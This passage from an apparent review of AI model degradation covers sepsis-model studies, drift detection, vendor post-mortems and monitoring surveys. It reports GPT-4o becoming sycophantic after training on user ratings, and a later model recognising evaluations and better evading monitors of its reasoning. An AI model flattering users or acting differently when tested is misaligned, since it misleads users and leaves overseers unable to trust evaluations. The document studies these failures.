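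The stays all date from 2018 and 2019, so the result shows that the model performed worse than Epic had reported, but not that it had declined. Part of the gap comes from how sepsis was defined. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that published results range from 0.47 to 0.83 across evaluations, a far larger spread than any fall over time in Kopanitsa's four systems.

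Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the model's alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this can't explain the whole rise. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients had had an alert, the share would have risen only to 14%. The rest of the increase must come from new patients or from higher scores.

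Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026), in *AI agents in clinical practice*, cite the 43% rise in alerts as an example of model drift, in which a model loses accuracy over time. But Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the additional alerts may have been correct. The change was also sudden, and staff noticed it. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them within about four weeks of its first COVID-19 admission.

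In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own patients. The first version had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged developed sepsis. The score needed to reach that threshold ranged from 14 to 37 between sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results.

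In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Wong and colleagues collected their data immediately after each site introduced the new version, so their study does not show how that version's performance changes over time.

Another kind of feedback may also have made their results too favourable. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt doctors to order both. The sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the switch, which is evidence against a large effect, and all the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version. But the rate could have stayed level if alerts prevented some cases and caused other patients to be counted as having sepsis.

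### Changed X-rays, unchanged scores

The Epic figures show a change in alerts but don't measure accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil et al., 2024) measures both a model's accuracy and changes in its inputs, using 239,235 chest X-rays that a hospital group in Ontario took before and after COVID-19 emerged. The model looks for 14 conditions. Its average AUROC stayed about the same through the first wave, while a separate detector that compared new images and model outputs with earlier ones detected the change, though with a delay.

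Tracking performance therefore did not reveal a change that was obvious to doctors. The model may have recognised its 14 conditions as well as before, so the tracking did not necessarily fail. But an average over a fixed list of conditions does not show how a model handles a disease that isn't on the list. Averages also hid changes within the list. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the overall scores changed by less than 3%, but the scores for individual conditions changed more.

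The detector also had weaknesses. It detected a 5% rise in the share of patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% rise for patients over 65, and Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. It detected a 40% increase in the share of men with 4,000 images in each group, but none of the increases they tested with 500. A large radiology provider might collect 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one could need months.

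An alarm about changed data also does not prove that a model has become worse. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) showed this with two other chest X-ray models, which turn an image into 1,024 numbers and then calculate their outputs from those numbers. Some changes to the numbers cancel out in that calculation. The researchers made six such changes, and every output stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. A monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, while a monitor on the outputs never did.

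The researchers then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, for example by adding blur or noise. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. A simple signal, the shift in the average predicted probability, was the most accurate predictor of how much the models' probability errors grew. Both models had scored below the researchers' own quality target on these images, so the percentages are weak evidence about hospital products. The six harmless changes still show that drift does not always make a model worse. The sensible response to a drift alarm is to retest the model on recent cases with known answers, as Kore and colleagues also recommend.

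### How models age outside medicine

The broadest comparison across industries is older and used simulated deployments. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, collected 32 sets of dated records covering weather, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 shares. They trained four standard types of model on one year of data from each set, then tested them on data from later dates. A model's age, dT, is the time since its training ended at t₀, and the relative error is

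E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the average squared error. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. By repeating this for randomly chosen training dates and ages, up to 20,000 times, they obtained a curve of error against age.

Performance declined with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and data. The decline was often uneven. On one data set, a neural network worked well for about a year and then deteriorated quickly, while a simple linear model remained accurate. In other cases, the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew. A monthly average would show little of that growth, and the customers with the worst errors would notice it first. Some models stayed accurate for years although their data drifted, which agrees with the later X-ray results.

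The 91% is a proportion of combinations and doesn't measure how far a typical model declined. For share prices, part of the rise in error may come from the measure used, because the squared error quadruples if a price doubles and the percentage error stays the same. The models also never went into service, so nobody reacted to their predictions or corrected their inputs.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, which its makers usually don't state. Newer work suggests that this date depends heavily on how engineers train the model. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared training methods on date-stamped hospital records. On data from Duke, a US health system, a model trained only on the most recent year lost 11.5% of its performance within two years, while one trained with the paper's own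 method lost 2.6%. A third method lost only 1.8% over eight years but had the poorest worst-case performance at the start. Stability alone is therefore a poor goal, because a mediocre model can remain stable for years.

*Temporal Generalization* (2025) tests models on news, academic papers, satellite pictures and school yearbook photographs from different periods, and reports widespread decline over time, even in large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a credit model on loans made through 2009 and tests it on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. After each year, its simulated lender can update the model using the outcomes of that year's loans. A real lender would often have to wait longer, because a loan made in December can default years later. The paper's drift measures usually compare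 each year with the previous three, which can hide a slow decline because the baseline moves too.

These are all retrospective tests on stored data. They can show that a model trained in one year would have done worse in another, but, like the experiments on agents, they leave out changes in how staff and suppliers behave.

### Language models and agents

No published study comparable to Kopanitsa's seems to have followed a multi-agent workflow in live use for many months while independent reviewers judged its results. Long-term field data on the quality of hosted language models within a company's own workflow also seem to be missing. Hosted models would be harder to study this way because Kopanitsa could rely on the four models staying the same, while a customer of a hosted service often can't.

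The closest substitute is a laboratory test. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows agents through many sessions on artificially generated timelines. The underlying models stay fixed, but reliability declines as the agents' stored memory changes. It declines sharply when an agent has to derive information from earlier entries. The insurer's agent would have to do this to work out how much of a policy limit remained after several claims. The decline can also be hard to notice because the replies may still be well formed. Mirto and colleagues recommend that teams decide in advance which changes, including changes in memory, invalidate earlier test evidence.

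Agents are already in use with little evidence of any kind. Xu and colleagues graded the evidence for 29 agents for health care and related work. Twenty had no peer-reviewed evaluation. The other nine had reached only the next grade, which covers early observation or simulation, and none had a prospective study of its effects in normal clinical work.

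## Case reports: failures that passed developers' checks

The companies behind the largest AI services have published several accounts of changes that passed their checks and then made a product worse. They date each change, name the checks that engineers ran, and describe how someone eventually found the fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, a fault researchers call sycophancy. A week after the release, OpenAI published a detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

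The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately, including fresher data and better use of feedback and memory. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time.

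OpenAI tested the combined model before release. Its offline evaluations of areas such as maths, coding and personality generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good results with users.

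Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. In the A/B test, users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that HH prolonged conversations and praised users too much. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a channel to discuss it.

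The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured ratings, preferences and usage. People who enjoy flattery rate it highly, so the flattery that the new reward signal encouraged also raised the test results.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On Tuesday it published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. It also decided to give hands-on testing more weight and to announce even subtle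 updates.

The April fault began suddenly, and users discovered it within days. But the late March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman later wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding. This is the moving baseline problem, in which developers cannot detect a fault by comparing a new version with the previous one because both versions share it.

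OpenAI also wasn't monitoring conversations for signs of psychological distress at the time. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but it isn't possible to tell from that count how many the updates caused. The sycophancy may have built up over two or more updates, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell without published scores for each version.

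### Three overlapping faults, August to September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had gotten worse. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults in the software and servers that run the models. The dates below come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* and the status updates in its *Model output quality* (2025).

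| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 August | A routing fault starts sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs |
| 25 August | A server misconfiguration causes stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| 26 August | New code for choosing the next word exposes a hidden compiler fault |
| 29 August | A routine load-balancing change increases the number of misrouted requests |
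| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
| 2 September | Anthropic reverses the misconfiguration |
| 4 September | Anthropic deploys a routing fix and withdraws the new word-choice code for the model Haiku 3.5 |
| 9 September | Anthropic announces that it has found and resolved two faults |
| 12 September | Anthropic withdraws the word-choice code for Opus 3 as well, after user reports |

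The change on 29 August was an ordinary adjustment to load balancing, which distributes requests so that no server gets too many. But it sent more short requests to the servers meant for long inputs, and the misrouted share rose as much as twentyfold. Routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the user's follow-up questions would probably go there too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints contradictory. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message.

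A small routing fault is hard to see in an average score, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model answers 90% of test questions correctly on the right servers and only 45% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.36 points. By the formula for comparing two versions, a team would need about 110,000 questions per version for an 80% chance of detecting that drop. If 16% are misrouted, the score falls by 7.2 points and about 350 questions per version are enough. Both figures assume that the test questions pass through the live routing. If they don't, no number of questions would reveal the fault.

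The compiler fault had a longer history. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and other software then picks one of the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its software for Google's TPU chips occasionally dropped the most likely token. Parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and gave different results for which token was most likely. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed.

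The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Failures could also depend on which operations ran beforehand or whether debugging tools were on. Correcting the precision therefore exposed the fault and made some answers worse, as in the correction cascades that Sculley and colleagues described.

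Anthropic had been using benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks and canary releases. The evaluations did not show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules protected users by restricting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback, but they also kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

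Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters, replaced the approximate method with an exact one, and planned tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

### Claude Code, March to April 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, consists of a Claude model plus instructions, tools and software that manages what the model remembers. In spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes to this surrounding software that lowered the quality of Claude Code's work, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Customers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

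On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Users had complained that the program sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. Internal tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits at medium effort, and Anthropic judged the loss acceptable. An engineer on the team, who writes on Hacker News as bcherny, defended the setting in April as a "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April after more customers objected.

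On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code resumes a session after more than an hour's break. The program was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it deleted old reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff.

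Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One affected message queues and ran only inside the company. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later ran its AI code reviewer on the faulty change again. Given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but the test used code already known to be faulty, so it does not measure how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound code.

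In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic told the model to write at most 25 words between uses of its tools and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April. The instruction had gone out on the same day as Opus 4.7, so users who saw worse work that week could not easily tell whether the new model or the software around it was the cause.

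Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a broad, irregular decline. A user who came to distrust Claude Code over those six weeks might well have called the decline gradual, although it consisted of separate steps. One user who wrote a detailed complaint could compare the program's behaviour with old session logs. On Hacker News, this user pointed out that Claude Code deletes logs after 20 days by default, which leaves most other users with only their memories to compare against.

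The post-mortem may be incomplete. After reading five sessions from another user, bcherny wrote that effort had been high throughout and that Claude had invented facts in turns where it did no reasoning. The suspected cause was a feature that lets the model decide how long to think at each turn, which the post-mortem does not list. InfoQ (2026) reports that users also pointed to Claude Code delegating work to Haiku, a cheaper model, which the post-mortem does not address either.

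Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, describes weeks in which Anthropic's replies implied that nothing was wrong. The outside measurements she cites don't establish how large the decline was. The security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality by tracking defects, security issues and task completion rates, but Nolan doesn't explain how the firm combined them into one figure. Another firm, Veracode, found little difference between models, with security flaws in 52% of coding tasks for Opus 4.7 and 51% for the older Opus 4.1.

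Anthropic decided that more of its staff should use exactly the version of Claude Code that customers get. It plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and to test the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also go through a trial period and a gradual rollout.

### A habit that grew from model to model

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slower process. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI looked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the search. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

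The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response elsewhere. In 76.2% of the data sets OpenAI examined, the reward signal for this personality had favoured answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI had applied the signal only when training the Nerdy personality, but such mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without that personality.

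OpenAI attributes the goblins to a feedback loop. Training rewards a playful style, some of the rewarded answers contain goblins, and OpenAI uses answers written by the model for further training. The model then produces more goblins, which can enter the next round of training. A similar loop occurs in the insurer's document store when approved letters become precedents for later ones.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. By then it had already begun training GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. Employees noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in its coding agent.

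No drop in test scores had revealed the problem. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but OpenAI counted them only because a researcher happened to have noticed a few. Even then, the early count looked harmless. The harm was trivial in this case, but the same loop could plausibly spread a more damaging habit.

### A catalogue of 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents in systems that combine several AI components. Their opening example is a workflow that searches documents and has a language model answer questions from them. Its F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59, and nobody noticed for 11 days. F1 combines precision P, the share of what a system returns that is right, with recall R, the share of what it should have returned that it did return:

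F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a system should find sixteen facts and returns ten, eight of them correct, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. Paul and Nandy do not say how the score was calculated for this workflow.

The search represented each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and looked for documents whose embeddings were close to the question's. When engineers rebuilt the index, the scaling of the embeddings changed. Afterwards, 40% of the top-ranked documents were irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent but wrong answers from them. Paul and Nandy add in their workshop slides that every component's health check passed throughout.

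They attribute the failure to a shift in cosine similarity. For a question q and a document d, this is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Scaling cannot change the cosine, because the formula divides by the lengths of both lists. The explanation makes sense if the search engine skipped this division on the assumption that all lengths were 1. For the question (1, 0), document A at (0.8, 0.6) has a cosine of 0.8 and document B at (1.2, 1.6) has a cosine of 0.6, so A is the better match. Without the division, A still scores 0.8 but B scores 1.2, so B ranks first only because its length is 2 instead of 1.

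In a similar case, a scheduled job rebuilt an index with a new embedding model while the old model was still embedding users' questions. The average similarity dropped from 0.78 to 0.41, but the search kept returning the usual number of documents, and nine days passed before a user's complaint led to an investigation. Paul and Nandy argue that monitoring individual components cannot detect such failures. However, the search component calculates the similarity itself, so monitoring it would have revealed the failure on the first day if engineers had set an alarm on average similarity rather than on speed and availability.

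#### How the incidents were chosen

Of the 150 incidents, 97 come from public reports and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, and 53 come from companies' anonymised records. Every incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users visibly or alert an on-call engineer. Two researchers coded the incidents independently and merged their codes into 23 failure modes. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling differences.

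| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most common mode |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | Outdated or mismatched search index |
| Generation | 31 | Invented answers from irrelevant documents |
| Tools | 29 | Slow tool that holds up everything else |
| Orchestration | 28 | Endless retries or loops |
| Integration | 24 | Data that changes type between components |

Paul and Nandy conclude that such systems fail between components rather than within them. Their method partly builds in this result, because they included only systems with interacting components and sorted failures by the boundary where they began. The catalogue cannot show what share of all failures comes from interactions between components.

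In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed its health checks. People took 4.2 days on average to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. Both figures cover only failures that somebody eventually found and explained.

At least one description is doubtful. A threshold of 0.85 reportedly became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between a Python program and a TypeScript program, failed a check for exact equality and caused the loss of 23% of results. Both languages store these two numbers as the same value in their standard number format, so the check should have passed. Either the figures contain a misprint or the failure had a different cause.

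#### Checks between components

Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components, including a document search, a language model and four external tools. They injected one fault for each of the 23 failure modes, such as a silently swapped embedding model, and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each of five safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it does | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
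| Circuit breaker | Cuts off a component after repeated failures and sends a fallback answer | A fault reaches 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 | Under 2 ms, plus 30 seconds of fallback answers when triggered |
| Output quality gate | Scores what one component passes to the next | Catches 73% of silent declines | 120 ms per request |
| Component isolation | Gives each component its own memory and request limits | 28% of simultaneous requests suffer instead of 78% | 18% more peak memory |
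| Semantic validator | Checks whether an output makes sense as well as its format | Catches 81% of errors in meaning that pass format checks | 80–150 ms |
| Typed interface | Enforces an agreed data format at each handover | 92% fewer integration failures | 5–15 ms per handover |

The gate between search and language model blocks results whose average similarity is below 0.62, so it would have stopped the nine-day failure immediately. The percentages are probably too optimistic for real systems because Paul and Nandy tested safeguards against faults from their own catalogue, and an unfamiliar fault might leave similarity unchanged. Paul and Nandy also used a single design and did not run the experiments in live production.

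Using three or more safeguards together reportedly reduces average recovery time by 71%, from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes, compared with unstructured monitoring, an admittedly naive baseline. For silent failures, saving 20 minutes matters little if detection takes four days, so the 73% figure for quality gates is more relevant. The paper states that no single safeguard addresses more than 40% of failure modes, but the slides give 40% as the largest reduction in recovery time from a single safeguard.

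### Sudden onset and late discovery

The table classifies the individual failures by how they began. "Time in use" is the time from the harmful change to the first fix or rollback, except in the last three rows. For the two search failures, it is the time until someone noticed, and for the goblins, it is the time from the first count to when OpenAI discovered the cause.

| Failure | Onset | Time in use | Part played by interaction |
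|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o, April 2025 | Sudden | 4 days | Training changes combined badly |
| Misrouted requests | Sudden, with a sudden increase later | 30 days | Load balancing enlarged a routing fault |
| Stray characters | Sudden | 8 days | None reported |
| Compiler fault | Sudden | 9 days | A repair removed a workaround that hid the fault |
| Lower default effort | Sudden | 34 days | None, a deliberate trade-off |
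| Deleted reasoning | Sudden | 15 days | Memory management, programming interface and reasoning |
| Word limits | Sudden | 4 days | Combined with other instructions |
| Rescaled search index | Sudden | 11 days | Index and language model |
| Mismatched embedding models | Sudden | 9 days | Index and question encoder |
| Goblins | Gradual | About 4 months | A reward signal and reused training data |

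Nine of the ten cases began with a discrete change, so running the same test cases before and after it could in principle have revealed each failure, if the tests measured the right thing. Most involved some kind of interaction. The cases therefore give much stronger support to the claim that ordinary checks miss interactions than to the claim that they miss slow drift. The wider catalogue adds little about drift because Paul and Nandy did not record how quickly failures developed. The two failure modes most likely to include slow change (outdated indexes and questions that no longer resemble the documents) account for 18% of their incidents, and both of the index failures they describe in detail were sudden.

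Some of these failures also look like gaps in ordinary testing. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI released its update without one. A broader set of evaluations revealed the effect of the word limits. But developers often found the right test only after users had pointed them to the problem. The change that deleted reasoning is the best evidence that diligent testing can fail, because it passed every kind of check Anthropic applied.

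Published cases are a biased sample. A post-mortem needs an identifiable cause, preferably with a date, and a decline caused by hundreds of small edits may have neither. This could partly explain why most of the published cases are sudden faults. Faults that checks catch before release rarely get a post-mortem either, so the cases don't show how often checks succeed. Users found most of these failures, and a company with millions of users gets far more complaints than an insurer that handles 200 claims a day. The companies also choose what to disclose, as the differing accounts of OpenAI's expert testing show.

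*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) finds that 19 of 36 verifiable public incidents (53%) were silent, meaning that people discovered them only through audits, complaints or manual review after weeks or months. Paul and Nandy's figure of 51% is close but measures something different, because their silent failures lasted days on average. Bajaj also discusses the British Post Office's Horizon system as an AI failure, although it was conventional accounting software. Bajaj acknowledges that public collections of incidents suffer from reporting bias, so neither percentage is an estimate for AI systems in general.

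### Models that recognise tests

Release checks are useful only if a model behaves in use as it did in testing, and this assumption is becoming less safe. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main findings of the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its November models. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had already cautioned, in a September addition to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

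If a model recognises 80% of test cases and always behaves well in those, only 60 of 300 clean results are informative. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate in use rises from about 1% to about 5%. Comparisons between versions also become less reliable, because a new model that recognises more tests can match the old one's score while behaving worse in use. Mowshowitz makes a similar argument about the unchanged alignment scores of OpenAI's latest models. However, recognising a test does not prove that a model acts differently in it, and the problem is probably greater for tests of honesty or rule-following than for tests of whether a model can read an invoice.

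## Surveys: what organisations test and monitor

The companies in the case reports employ many engineers to test their products and still missed serious faults. Most organisations have fewer resources and publish little about their failures, so surveys and interviews are the main evidence of what they check. A team may overlook a slow decline because no suitable method exists, in which case more research would help, or because it does not use existing methods, in which case more money or better management would help.

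### What researchers have studied

There are many methods for detecting change, including drift detectors in machine learning and control charts in factories, but researchers who study agents have mostly worked on other subjects. Mirto and colleagues classified 262 papers on validating agents, each by its most central subject.

| Main subject | All papers | Before 2025 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
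| Behaviour, such as completing tasks | 105 | 14 | 91 |
| Safety | 61 | 11 | 50 |
| Groups of agents | 47 | 8 | 39 |
| Regulation | 35 | 13 | 22 |
| Whether evidence stays valid over time | 14 | 7 | 7 |

Papers on behaviour increased more than sixfold between the two periods, while papers on lasting validity stayed at seven and their share fell from 13% to 3%.

The papers came mainly from a search of five databases, which returned 4,767 different records from January 2019 to March 2026. One reviewer screened these by title and abstract, added 49 candidates from citations and informal sources such as blogs, and assessed 555 papers in full. Nobody rechecked a sample of the rejected papers, so the number of relevant papers missed is unknown. A second reviewer independently classified the 262 papers. The two agreed on 226, and the second reviewer put 10 papers in the smallest group, compared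 with the first reviewer's 14.

The count measures only research attention, since Mirto and colleagues did not assess the quality of the papers. One excellent method for detecting decline could be more useful to the insurer than a hundred weak benchmarks. They also excluded studies of models that only make predictions, and much of the research on drift concerns those models. A cumulative-sum chart works on an agent's error rate even if no one has published a paper about that use.

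The review contains better evidence of a missing method, because Mirto and colleagues also recorded what kind of method each paper contributes. Of the 47 papers mainly about groups of agents, 36 contribute benchmarks, but none contributes a way to detect changes after deployment and trigger a new validation. A team would need such a method to catch a failure that is both gradual and emergent. However, a single reviewer did this labelling, and papers filed under other subjects may contain relevant methods.

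### What teams with agents do

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers online. They received 306 valid survey responses between July and October 2025, 86 of them about agents in production or pilot use. They recruited people through an AI summit, a meetup, an online course and social media, so there is no meaningful response rate.

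Every question was optional, and only 31 people with deployed agents answered the one about evaluation. Of these, 23 (74%) relied on people to judge the agent's output, 16 (52%) used a language model as a judge, and 13 (42%) used fixed rules. Even if the 31 were a random sample, the true share that relies on people could be from about 57% to 86%. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is.

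Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark, a conventional check that uses a fixed set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on A/B tests, user feedback and live monitoring. Without a fixed set, a team can't run two versions on the same cases or easily compare its tenth release with its first.

One team automates insurance claims in three fixed steps: looking up the coverage, reviewing whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifying risks. A language model scores its confidence in each response. Experts review the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the others. Without the random sample, they would not see errors the model made with high confidence. The team's other feedback comes late, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

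A small sample is still a slow way to find a gradual decline. If the imaginary insurer's experts rechecked 5% of its 200 daily claims, they would see 50 in a five-day week. They would find about one error a week at an error rate of 2%, and about two if the rate doubled.

Many teams also limit how far an agent can go alone. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. If each step independently succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of an error-free run is 90% over ten steps and 82% over twenty. The limit keeps errors from accumulating within one task if the person checks carefully, but it doesn't prevent a decline over months, during which that person may start to check less carefully.

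### What hospitals do

Surveys of hospitals have a much clearer sample. The American Hospital Association's (2026) latest information technology questionnaire for US hospitals still includes questions on AI, but the most recent results on monitoring seem to be from 2024. That year 2,253 hospitals (51% of those surveyed) responded, and researchers weighted the answers to represent all non-federal acute care hospitals.

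*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their patient record systems. The table shows how many of those hospitals had checked their models on local data.

| Check on local data | At least a few models | Most or all models | Respondent didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
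| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The results depend somewhat on which hospitals the researchers include. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey but also counted hospitals whose models are not part of the record system. They found that 53% monitored most or all of their models after deployment and 33% did none of the three checks for most of their models.

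These figures probably overstate how many hospitals would notice a slow decline. The survey asked what share of models had undergone "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring", so a single check in the first month counts as much as monthly checks for years. A hospital that had measured the AUROC of Kopanitsa's System A once in its first six months would have found almost no change since validation. It could truthfully have reported that check and still missed the later fall. The questionnaire gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy measures but doesn't mention calibration, which declined earlier than AUROC in that system.

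However, hospitals are checking more of their models. The share that had checked most or all of them for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share for bias rose from 44% to 57%. In 2023, hospitals with high operating margins, those in larger health systems and those that built their own models were more likely to run local checks, according to Healthcare Dive's summary of *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, 62% of hospitals in larger systems monitored most or all of their models after launch, compared with 38% of independent ones. The methods are available to both groups, so much of this difference must come from whether hospitals use them.

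Some hospitals are adding language models before they have these checks in place. Everson and colleagues' figures imply that about 46% of hospitals that have predictive models and already use a language model in their record system did not report monitoring most of their predictive models.

#### A test of monitoring without the right answers

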